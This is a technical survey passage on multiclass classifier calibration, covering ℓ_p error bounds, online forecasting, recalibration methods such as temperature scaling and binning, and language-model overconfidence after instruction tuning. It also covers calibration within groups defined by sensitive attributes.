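Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error*, keep the whole probability vector and change how the errors add up. They divide the possible vectors into bins. For each bin $b$ and class $j$, let $\text{Err}(b, j)$ be the gap between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency, multiplied by the share of inputs in the bin. They combine these numbers with an exponent $p$ of at least 1:

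$$\text{Err}_p = \Bigl(\sum_b \sum_{j=1}^{K} \text{Err}(b, j)^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary sum, which is twice the binned ECE for strong calibration defined with the total variation distance. As $p$ grows, the largest errors count for more, and for $p = \infty$ only the largest one counts.

They prove that for every $p$ above 1, an algorithm can bring any classifier's error down to $\varepsilon$ with a manageable number of examples, while making its squared error at most slightly worse. The reason is that rare bins hardly matter. Suppose we ignore every bin that holds less than a share $\theta$ of the inputs. Each ignored error is at most $\theta$, and all of them together add up to at most 2, so their $p$-th powers add up to at most $2\theta^{p-1}$. This is no more than $\varepsilon^p$ if

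$$\theta = \frac{\varepsilon^{p/(p-1)}}{2^{1/(p-1)}}.$$

At most $1/\theta$ bins can be larger than $\theta$, however many bins there are. The number of examples required is about $1/\theta^2$, up to constant and logarithmic factors, and depends on the number of classes only through a logarithm. The table shows the result for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| $p$ | Bins that matter, at most | Order of examples needed |
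|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 1.5 | 4,000 | 16 million |
| 1.1 | about 10¹⁴ | about 10²⁸ |

The argument fails at $p = 1$ because $\theta^{p-1}$ is 1 no matter how small $\theta$ is. Rare bins can account for all of the error, so we can't ignore any of them. For exponents slightly above 1, the number of samples required is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ but too large to be practical.

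However, a larger exponent hides errors spread over many rare predictions. The next table compares the six-prediction classifier with the frozen one for ten classes, with each vector in its own bin.

| | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six predictions | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.017 |
| Frozen classifier | 1.47 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |

The frozen classifier is more than seven times as bad when measured by the ordinary sum, but with $p = 2$ it appears about 20 times better and easily meets a target of 0.01. If the error is small for a large exponent, no common prediction is badly wrong, but predictions that few people receive can still be.

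### Forecasting one day at a time

A related problem is how long a forecaster needs to become calibrated when it makes forecasts one at a time. Each day it announces a probability vector and then learns which class occurred. An adversary who knows the forecaster's method may pick the classes, so the forecaster must choose partly at random, as in the two-class case. The forecaster succeeds if the average gap between forecasts and class frequencies is at most $\varepsilon$, where days are grouped by the whole vector announced.

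Foster and Vohra showed in the 1990s that this is possible, but their method chooses among the points of a fine grid and needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^K$ days. Some researchers conjectured that exponential time was unavoidable. In *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, Peng (2025) disproved this for any fixed accuracy with a forecaster that needs about $K^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ days, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

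The method divides time into long periods, each long period into shorter ones, and so on through about $\log(K)/\varepsilon^2$ levels. At each level, a sub-forecaster reports the class frequencies so far in the current period. Each day the forecaster picks a level at random and announces that level's frequencies.

Recent frequencies are a poor guide to what comes next at a given level only if the frequencies keep changing within that level's periods. The outcomes in each shorter period are then less varied than those in the longer one. Entropy, which measures this variety, lies between 0 and $\log K$, so it cannot drop much at every level. At most levels, recent frequencies are therefore a good guide to what comes next.

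Peng also proved that about $K^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ days are necessary, so the time cannot be polynomial in $K$ if the required error shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. In 2025, Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues extended the upper bound to other kinds of forecast with an algorithm called TreeCal. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) then reduced the time to $K^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ days. Its forecaster stores weighted averages of past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on going back in time, and picks among the stored averages using the same weights.

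The table shows roughly how many days it takes to reach an error of 0.1, assuming the unspecified constants in the exponents are 1 and ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Classes | Grid method | Peng | Fishelson and Mohri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ | 10³⁰ |

All of these numbers are far larger than the number of forecasts in any real record, so the results are useful for showing what is possible in principle.

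The new forecasters do not conflict with the exponential limit on testing, because a test must work for whatever vectors a classifier reports, while a forecaster can choose which vectors to announce and reuse them. If the outcomes came from a fixed population instead of an adversary, always reporting the base rates would be enough. The new forecasters share the base-rate model's main weakness, which is that it predicts from class frequencies alone. Huang and colleagues show that the exponential requirement returns in the worst case once the forecasts must also be calibrated within suitably chosen groups.

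## What recalibration methods repair

Recalibration methods fit their adjustments to labelled data held out from training. They differ in the corrections they can make, and so in which notions of calibration they can restore.

### Temperature scaling

A neural network computes a number called a logit for each class, and then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every logit $z_k$ by the same positive number $T$, the temperature:

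$$\hat{v}_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{v_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j v_j^{1/T}}$$

The second form needs only the original probabilities $v_k$. A temperature above 1 flattens the vector and one below 1 sharpens it. The usual choice is the temperature that minimizes log loss on the held-out data, where log loss is the average negative log of the probability given to the true class.

Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to 1. The square roots of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) are 0.775, 0.548 and 0.316, which rescale to about (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). Suppose the true frequencies among inputs with this prediction are (0.47, 0.13, 0.40). Scaling corrects the confidence, which was 0.13 too high, but the second class's probability is still 0.20 too high and the third's is less than half what it should be. The total variation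 distance from the true frequencies falls only from 0.30 to 0.21.

No temperature can correct the other two entries. If one class has a higher probability than another, it still does after both are raised to the power $1/T$, so the second class stays ahead of the third. For the same reason, temperature scaling never changes the predicted class or the accuracy. It divides the log of the ratio between any two classes' probabilities by the same $T$ for every input. It can therefore correct a network whose log ratios are all too extreme by the same factor, but not an error specific to one class.

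Many networks seem to have roughly that kind of error. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal. Panchenko and colleagues connect this to neural collapse, in which the last layer of a well-trained network approaches a symmetric arrangement with every class equally far from every other. Only the overall size of the arrangement can still vary, and changing the temperature is equivalent to changing that size. They add that overconfidence can still differ between classes, which is a reason to look for more flexible corrections.

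### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet methods

Vector scaling replaces each logit $z_k$ with $w_k z_k + b_k$, so each class has its own factor and shift. A shift multiplies the class's probability by a constant before the vector is rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, multiplying the three entries by 0.78, 0.43 and 4 gives exactly the right frequencies. But the same multipliers apply to every other input. They turn (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into about (0.30, 0.10, 0.61), which changes the predicted class from the first to the third. This is an improvement only if the classifier also underestimates the third class's probability for that input.

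Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus a shift. This lets it correct confusions between particular classes, for example by raising the probability of class 2 whenever that of class 8 is high. But it has $K^2 + K$ parameters to fit, which is 10,100 for 100 classes. When Guo and colleagues fitted it on 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, the weak calibration error of their 110-layer ResNet rose from 16.53 to 25.49 percent, while vector scaling reduced it to 1.32 percent. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, matrix scaling did not converge.

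Kull and colleagues proposed Dirichlet calibration, which uses the same formula but starts from the logs of the probabilities, so it works for any classifier. It is meant to achieve strong calibration by estimating the class frequencies that go with each probability vector. To limit overfitting on neural networks, they penalise large shifts and large weights between different classes. They also tested a simpler version on 231 combinations of a dataset and a non-neural classifier. It had the best average rank on a test of class-wise calibration and passed the test more than 60 percent of the time.

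The gains on neural networks were smaller. The table shows class-wise errors for a wide ResNet. The CIFAR-100 figures must be sums over the classes, because they exceed $2/K = 0.02$, the maximum for an average over $K = 100$ classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.095 | 0.420 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.048 | 0.186 |
| Vector scaling | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Dirichlet calibration, with the penalty | 0.029 | 0.180 |

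Temperature scaling alone removes at least half of the class-wise error, even though it treats all classes alike, because much of that error was general overconfidence. The class-specific methods remove a good part of the rest when there are ten classes, but little of it when there are a hundred.

### Binning, one yes-or-no question at a time

Histogram binning is a nonparametric method that sorts held-out examples into bins by predicted probability and replaces every prediction in a bin with the observed frequency of the positive class in that bin. It was designed for two classes, and Gupta and Ramdas extend it to more by splitting each notion of calibration into two-class problems.

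For top-label calibration, Gupta and Ramdas take the examples with a given predicted class and check whether each prediction was right. Recalibrating on these results changes the confidence but not the predicted class. For class-wise calibration, they take all the examples and check, for each class in turn, whether each example belongs to it. The resulting probabilities need not sum to 1, and Gupta and Ramdas don't rescale them to do so, although most earlier work did.

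They compared the methods on four networks, using 5,000 images for recalibration and 15 bins. These are the results for ResNet-50.

| | Top-label error, CIFAR-10 | Top-label error, CIFAR-100 | Class-wise error, CIFAR-10 | Class-wise error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.025 | 0.118 | 0.0046 | 0.0022 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.114 | 0.0042 | 0.0020 |
| Vector scaling | 0.020 | 0.113 | 0.0035 | 0.0020 |
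| Dirichlet calibration | 0.019 | 0.322 | 0.0035 | 0.0066 |
| Binning by predicted class | 0.020 | 0.143 | – | – |
| Binning by class, rescaled | 0.018 | 0.081 | 0.0050 | 0.0023 |
| Binning by class, not rescaled | – | – | 0.0028 | 0.0016 |

Binning by predicted class helps with ten classes but does harm with a hundred. Gupta and Ramdas prove that if every bin holds at least $k$ held-out examples, the expected error is at most $\sqrt{1/(2k)}$ for any data distribution. Dividing 5,000 images among 100 predicted classes, with 15 bins each, leaves about three images per bin, and the resulting bound of 0.39 is too loose to be useful. Binning by class, regardless of which class was predicted, uses all 5,000 images for every class. Each bin then holds about 333 images, and the bound is 0.04.

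With ten classes, binning by predicted class helps most in the worst case. Across the four networks, the largest gap for any predicted class and bin was between 0.28 and 0.77 before recalibration and between 0.07 and 0.11 after.

Binning by class without rescaling had the lowest class-wise error for all four networks on both datasets. Rescaling raised the class-wise error of ResNet-50 above that of the unrecalibrated network, although it also gave the lowest top-label error in the comparison. However, the unrescaled numbers are not a probability vector, so a user cannot calculate an expected payoff from them in the usual way. Both versions can also change which class ranks first, and Guo and colleagues found that binning by class tends to reduce accuracy for this reason.

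### Top-versus-all, for many classes

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* aims only for weak calibration. Its top-versus-all method labels each held-out example by whether the prediction was right, then fits any two-class recalibration method to those labels. Because it pools all the classes, it has enough data even for histogram binning.

A family of ResNets on ImageNet had an average weak calibration error of 15.26 percent. Binning by class reduced the error to 7.49 percent, temperature scaling to 2.65 percent and top-versus-all binning to 0.55 percent. On a version of ImageNet with 10,450 classes, temperature scaling raised a vision transformer's error from 6.27 to 8.92 percent, while top-versus-all binning reduced it to 0.12 percent. Vector scaling overfitted with 1,000 classes unless a penalty kept its factors close to 1. Dirichlet calibration sometimes failed completely,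 and raised the error of one family of models from 1.96 to 32.03 percent.

Top-versus-all also changes the fitted temperature, as the earlier example shows. Suppose every input received (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the true frequencies were (0.47, 0.13, 0.40). Minimizing the ordinary log loss would give a temperature of about 25, because a temperature can raise the third class's probability only by flattening the whole vector. The result would be roughly (0.34, 0.33, 0.32), with a confidence that is much too low. The top-versus-all loss compares the confidence only with whether the prediction was right, and minimizing it gives a temperature of about 2.

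The method does not deliberately adjust the probabilities of the other classes and, according to the paper, is not expected to improve class-wise calibration. Panchenko and colleagues describe a variant that corrects the confidence and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other classes, which would give (0.47, 0.265, 0.265) here. A classifier can therefore be weakly calibrated even after discarding everything it had learned about the relative probabilities of the classes it did not predict.

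The next table compares the methods, assuming 1,000 classes and 15 bins.

| Method | Numbers to fit | Notion it aims at | Can it change the predicted class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Weak | No |
| Vector scaling | 2,000 | Class-wise, roughly | Yes |
| Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration | 1,001,000 | Strong | Yes |
| Binning by predicted class | 15,000 | Top-label | No |
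| Binning by class | 15,000 | Class-wise | Yes |
| Top-versus-all binning | 15 | Weak | No |

### An error that all of them leave in place

No method in the table repairs the six-prediction classifier of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, even with unlimited data. This classifier passes every weaker check but has a strong calibration error of 0.1. The binning methods leave it unchanged because the frequencies they estimate already match the predictions. Temperature, vector, matrix and Dirichlet methods, fitted to the logs of its probabilities, also leave it unchanged. For each class, the errors average to zero over all predictions with the same value in any one entry, so no adjustment of the weights or shifts lowers the log loss.

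*h-calibration* (2025) aims at strong calibration, and its definition implies it, but its training procedure has the same problem. The procedure sorts the probabilities of all classes into one list and compares averages within a sliding window. Over a large window, the errors of the six predictions cancel.

This classifier is easy to recalibrate by replacing each of its six vectors with the class frequencies observed when the classifier predicts it. With many possible vectors, this method needs the same impractical amount of data as a direct test. Panchenko and colleagues note that computing the strong calibration error is as hard as recalibrating, since anyone who knew the true frequencies for each vector could report them instead.

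### Newer image classifiers are often underconfident

The overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in 2017 is no longer typical of image classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer architectures, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones on ImageNet. The newer models were more accurate but had larger errors in weak calibration, because they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt was 86.2 percent accurate with a calibration error of 9.4 percent, compared with 81.8 and 3.8 percent for an older vision transformer.

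Temperature scaling easily repairs this kind of error, reducing it to 1.6 percent for ConvNeXt and 2.1 percent for the vision transformer. But the repair holds only for images like those used to fit the temperature. Blurring or otherwise corrupting the photographs lowers accuracy more than confidence. This offsets the newer models' underconfidence, so their calibration improves even without temperature scaling. A temperature fitted on clean images removes the underconfidence that would have offset the drop in accuracy. On the most heavily corrupted images, EVA's calibration error was 3.4 percentage points higher with temperature scaling than without recalibration.

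ImageNet results may not carry over to medicine either. On four biomedical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

### Language models before and after instruction tuning

A language model can act as a classifier by answering multiple-choice questions, and the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D form its probability vector. A base model is trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests, often with reinforcement learning that rewards answers people prefer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used MMLU, a set of questions from 57 subjects, to test six open models before and after instruction tuning.

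| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

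Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. The average calibration error rose by 15.8 percentage points, of which 13.1 came from the tuning itself and the rest from presenting the question in chat format.

The paper says its error pools the probabilities of all four options, but the figures look too large for that. At an accuracy of 58.1 percent, the smaller Gemma model's pooled Brier score could be at most 0.32, and the paper gives 0.42. The figures are consistent with using only the probability of the chosen answer, so they are probably weak calibration errors.

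Part of the overconfidence depends on whether the answer appears to be the model's own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked tuned models whether a given answer was true, average confidence was 15.8 points higher if the answer appeared as the model's own than if it appeared as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced calibration error by 9.8 points on average, with no retraining.

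In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found the same deterioration in most of the model families they tested. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception. Results for models trained to reason at length before answering varied by developer. gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all their probability on one letter, but the probabilities of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as the base models' or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but could not test it because the developers do not publish the details.

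Such a collapse limits what recalibration can do. If a model is almost equally confident about every answer, temperature scaling can lower its average confidence to match its accuracy, but it cannot identify which answers are doubtful. The calibration error would be low and the confidence nearly useless, like the base-rate model's predictions. Müller and colleagues had more success when they sampled ten responses to each prompt and used how often the final answers agreed as the measure of confidence. This measure was well calibrated even for long chains of reasoning.

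*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) likewise groups answers by meaning. It found that base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Further training or step-by-step reasoning could undo this, and step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics problems. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to incentives. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help the score, and developers who optimise for accuracy alone have no reason to notice that calibration has worsened.

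None of these studies of language models reports a class-wise or strong calibration error among its main results. Class-wise calibration would be less informative here than strong calibration, because the letter B means something different in every question, so it would mostly reveal a preference for certain letters. Strong calibration also covers the probabilities of the options the model did not choose. Little work has measured whether those probabilities are calibrated, before or after tuning.

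A low weak error can also hide grouping loss, the variation in true probabilities among inputs with the same prediction. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for kinds of question on which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident, without specifying the kinds in advance. Their method learns to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the errors of neighbouring questions.

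They found such patterns in many, but not all, of the combinations of twelve language models and four benchmarks they tested. Where the patterns were strong, temperature scaling often left large errors within particular kinds of question. Correcting the confidence on each question by the average error of its neighbours reduced those errors.

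## Calibration within groups defined by a sensitive attribute

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar searched for kinds of input on which a classifier is miscalibrated, without specifying those kinds in advance. When a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or language defines the groups, they are already known and each can be checked directly. A classifier has group-wise calibration if it passes an ordinary calibration check separately in every group.

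### The weak and the strong version

Let $A$ be the sensitive attribute. Strong group-wise calibration is the condition

$$P\bigl(Y = k \,\bigm|\, g(X) = v,\ A = a\bigr) = v_k$$

for every class $k$, every group $a$ and every vector $v$ that the classifier reports in that group. If the skin-lesion classifier reports (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for 100 women and 100 men, then 10 lesions in each group must be malignant. Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models*, use this definition for any number of classes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call the two-outcome version "calibration within groups".

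Weak group-wise calibration concerns only the confidence:

$$P\bigl(Y = \arg\max g(X) \,\bigm|\, \max g(X) = p,\ A = a\bigr) = p.$$

The strong version implies the weak one, for the same reason as in the whole population. One can define top-label and class-wise versions in the same way.

### Equal frequencies, but the wrong ones

Suppose 20 percent of lesions with the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) are malignant among both women and men, where the last entry is the predicted probability of malignancy. The prediction has the same meaning for both sexes, but it understates the risk by half. The classifier meets a looser condition, usually called sufficiency, which requires that the outcome not depend on the group among people with the same prediction.

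Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, point out that both conditions have been called "calibration". Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, shows that their formal definitions differ only slightly. The strict definition requires the frequencies in the two groups to equal both each other and the score $r$, while the looser one requires only that they equal each other.

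*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) describes group-wise calibration as overall calibration combined with no dependence on the sensitive attribute. If the outcome frequencies for a given prediction are the same in every group, they match the frequencies in the whole population, which overall calibration makes equal to the prediction.

Given enough data, it is therefore easy to make a score that satisfies sufficiency group-wise calibrated. Benger and Ligett (2026) note in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that relabelling the score's values is enough. In the example, one would replace (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with the observed frequencies for both women and men. If the frequencies differ between the sexes, no single replacement can be right for both.

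With several classes, sufficiency can also hold for the whole vector but fail for the confidence. Suppose predictions of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) are right 80 percent of the time in both groups, and predictions of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) are right 40 percent of the time in both. If three quarters of the women with confidence 0.6 receive the first vector, but a quarter of the men with that confidence do, the accuracy at that confidence is 70 percent for women and 50 percent for men. Strong group-wise calibration rules this out, because both vectors would then be right 60 percent of the time in each group, so the accuracy would be 60 percent however they were mixed.

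Benger and Ligett stress that even perfectly group-calibrated scores generally violate sufficiency once a threshold turns them into yes-or-no decisions. For example, suppose a hospital treats everyone whose risk of a disease is above 0.5, and the treated women all have a risk of 0.9 while the treated men all have a risk of 0.6. Then 90 percent of the treated women have the disease but only 60 percent of the treated men do, even though every score is correct.

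### From the groups to the whole population

Group-wise calibration implies overall calibration. Among all inputs with the prediction $v$, the frequency of a class is an average of its frequencies in the groups, weighted by each group's share of those inputs:

$$P(Y = k \mid g(X) = v) = \sum_a P(A = a \mid g(X) = v)\; P(Y = k \mid g(X) = v, A = a).$$

If the classifier is strongly calibrated in every group, the last factor is always $v_k$. The weights add up to 1, so the sum is also $v_k$. The same argument works for weak calibration, with confidence in place of the vector. It also shows that, without binning, the overall calibration error is at most the average of the group errors, weighted by group size.

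The converse fails because errors in different groups can cancel out. The following constructed examples have two groups of equal size, women and men, and a classifier that outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for everyone.

| | Benign | Precancerous | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for everyone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Example 1, women | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Example 1, men | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Example 2, women | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
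| Example 2, men | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In both examples the frequencies average to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the classifier is strongly calibrated overall. In Example 1 it is not even weakly calibrated in either group. It predicts "benign" with confidence 0.6, but that prediction is right for 80 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men. Among the men, precancerous lesions are more common than benign ones, so "benign" is not the best guess.

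In Example 2 the classifier is weakly calibrated in each group, because "benign" is right 60 percent of the time for both sexes. But it assigns each lesion a 10 percent risk of malignancy, when 20 percent of the women's lesions and none of the men's are malignant. A doctor who removes only lesions with a predicted risk of at least 15 percent would therefore leave all of these in place, including the women's malignant ones. Checking class-wise calibration by group would reveal this problem, but checking only confidence by group would not.

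### An error that only the strong group-wise check finds

A third constructed example uses the six-prediction classifier of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, which passes every weaker check even though each prediction is off by 0.1 for class 1 and by 0.1 in the opposite direction for class 2. Suppose that women have the class frequencies of the original example, and that the errors for men are the same size but in the opposite direction. For instance, among people who receive the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the class frequencies are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for women and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for men. Each of the six predictions is as common among women as among men.

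The errors cancelled within each weaker check for the original classifier, and they still cancel when every sign is reversed. The classifier is therefore weakly, top-label and class-wise calibrated among women and among men. It is also strongly calibrated overall, because for each vector the women's error is the opposite of the men's. But its strong calibration error is 0.1 in each group.

The earlier bet on class 1 against class 2, with its fee of 0.15, shows who bears the loss. The table covers the three predictions at which a user who trusts them accepts the bet.

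| Prediction | Gain the user expects | Average gain, women | Average gain, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | +0.35 | +0.55 | +0.15 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.35 |
| Total | +0.55 | +0.35 | +0.75 |

Across both groups combined, the user gains exactly what the predictions imply. Suppose the bet stands for a treatment that helps patients in class 1 and harms those in class 2. Men then benefit more than twice as much as women, and for two of the three predictions, the treatment does women more harm than good.

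### Small groups and the choice of groups

Calibration errors can cancel even when the groups differ greatly in size. Suppose women make up only 5 percent of the people who receive a confidence of 0.6. The prediction could be right for 22 percent of the women and 62 percent of the men, since 0.05 × 0.22 + 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.6. The men's error of 0.02 would be hard to notice, but it offsets an error of 0.38 among the women.

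A classifier that is calibrated for women and for men may still be miscalibrated for older women, if the error for younger women offsets it. Requiring calibration in every conceivable group is not a solution because, as Hu points out, only a perfect predictor could achieve it. For any other predictor, one can define a group that contains only the people it got wrong. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) notes that the usual definition requires groups that are specified in advance or easily computed from the inputs. A claim of group-wise calibration is therefore hard to interpret unless the groups are listed.

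### Why calibration fails in some groups

One cause is that people with the same prediction have different risks, and the groups contain different proportions of high-risk and low-risk people. At the skin clinic, the true frequencies were (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) for narrow lesions and (0.5, 0.32, 0.18) for wide ones, while the base-rate model reported (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for all of them. Suppose three quarters of the women's lesions are narrow, but only a quarter of the men's. Malignancy then has a frequency of 0.06 among women and 0.14 among men, so the base-rate model's prediction of 0.1 is too high for women and too low for men. A model that reports the true frequencies for each width is calibrated in both groups, provided that lesions of the same width carry the same risk for both sexes.

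In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group. This doesn't limit the theory, since the features can include the group itself. When the condition holds for the features that a classifier actually sees, the ideal classifier is automatically group-wise calibrated, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes. The groups may still differ greatly. In an example from *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) with a single yes-or-no feature, one group makes up 90 percent of the people with the feature and 10 percent of those without it. Group membership then helps predict the outcome, but only through the feature, and a globally calibrated score based on the feature is calibrated in both groups.

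If lesions of the same width are riskier for men, and nothing else in the photograph explains the difference, better use of the photograph cannot help. The classifier needs either the patient's sex or a measurement of whatever causes the difference.

Scarce data is another cause. Training usually minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group that makes up 1 percent of them has little effect on the result, and a pattern specific to that group is hard to distinguish from chance. Brahmbhatt and colleagues cite work that attributes unfairness to underfitting, because underfitted models stay too close to the overall class frequencies, with the base-rate model as the extreme case. They also cite an argument that collecting more data is the proper remedy for small samples and unmeasured variables.

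Finally, the labels may shift in one group. Suppose the skin-lesion classifier starts out strongly calibrated for both sexes, each with base rates of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Among men the rates then change to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), while lesions of each class look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, we can find the new class frequencies among men who receive a given prediction by multiplying each entry by the ratio of the new base rate to the old one, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. For the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), this gives about (0.507, 0.296, 0.197), so the classifier now predicts about half the actual risk of malignancy for these men.

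Labels can also record different things in different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues describe tools that estimate a defendant's risk of recidivism, by which they mean future arrest. If the police are more likely to arrest offenders from one group, a score can match the arrest rate in both groups and still misstate how often their members commit offences, an error that arrest records alone would not reveal.

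### A limit for predictors blind to the group

Sometimes no training method can produce strong group-wise calibration. Suppose a classifier does not take sex as an input, and the inputs it does take have the same distribution for women and men. If any class has a different base rate in the two groups, the classifier cannot be strongly calibrated in both.

The proof uses a property of calibrated predictions that both Brahmbhatt and colleagues and Benger and Ligett derive. Under strong group-wise calibration, the average prediction in each group equals the group's base rate:

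$$E\bigl[g_k(X) \mid A = a\bigr] = P(Y = k \mid A = a).$$

If a classifier is calibrated within a group, class $k$ occurs with frequency $v_k$ among the group's members who receive the vector $v$. Averaged over all the vectors the group receives, these frequencies give the group's base rate, which therefore equals its average prediction. A classifier that sees only $X$ produces the same distribution of predictions in both groups when $X$ has the same distribution in both, so their average predictions are equal. Calibration within both groups would then make their base rates equal, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. Adding randomness to the predictions does not help, since their averages are still the same.

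Brahmbhatt and colleagues give an example in which 20 percent of the women and 70 percent of the men are doctors, and the rest are nurses. If the inputs contain no information about a person's sex, a classifier's average predicted probability of "doctor" is the same number $m$ for both groups. The distances from $m$ to 0.2 and to 0.7 add up to at least 0.5. If the groups are equally large, the class-wise error for "doctor", averaged over the two groups, is therefore at least 0.25 for any such classifier.

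The proof also applies to class-wise calibration within groups, but not to weak calibration within groups. Weak calibration makes a group's average confidence equal to its accuracy, so it only requires the two groups to have the same accuracy. In Example 2, the classifier outputs the same vector for everyone and is weakly calibrated for both sexes, even though their base rates differ. A developer who checks only confidence could therefore conclude that the limit does not apply to a group-blind classifier.

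Real inputs usually reveal something about the group, but some developers try to remove this information in the hope of making predictions fairer. If they remove all of it and base rates differ, the conditions of the proof hold. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, inputs that reveal nothing about the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, have no predictive value.

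Multicalibration extends group-wise calibration to many overlapping groups. *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) treats problems without a single ideal predictor as a separate, "agnostic" case of multicalibration.

### What ordinary training achieves

Liu and colleagues give a more encouraging result than this limit. They prove that training a model only to minimise its loss, without regard to fairness, tends to produce approximate calibration within each group.

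The theorem concerns problems with two outcomes, where $Y$ is 0 or 1 and a score $f(X)$ estimates the probability of 1. Its calibration gap is the average distance between the score and the frequency of positive outcomes among people with the same score and the same group:

$$\text{cal}_f(A) = E\,\bigl|\,f(X) - E[Y \mid f(X), A]\,\bigr|.$$

The benchmark is the ideal score $f^B = E[Y \mid X, A]$, which uses both the inputs and the group. If $L(f)$ is the average loss of the score and $L^*$ is that of the benchmark, then

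$$\text{cal}_f(A) \le 4\sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L^*}{\kappa}}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ depends on the loss function and is 1 for squared loss. The same bound holds for the sufficiency gap. The bound applies to any score, however it was obtained, and to a broad class of losses that includes squared and logistic loss.

For squared loss, the calibration gap satisfies a tighter bound without the factor of 4. Among people with the same score and group, the frequency of positive outcomes is the average of $f^B$. The calibration gap is therefore at most the average distance between $f$ and $f^B$, which is at most the square root of the average squared distance. This average squared distance equals the excess loss, $L(f) - L^*$.

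For a single group, the excess loss is divided by the group's share of the population before the square root is taken, because in the worst case all of the excess loss falls on that group. The table shows the resulting bounds.

| Excess squared loss | Average gap over all groups | Gap in a group of 25 percent | Gap in a group of 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
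| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The guarantee is weak for small groups, and it improves slowly, since halving the gap requires a quarter of the excess loss.

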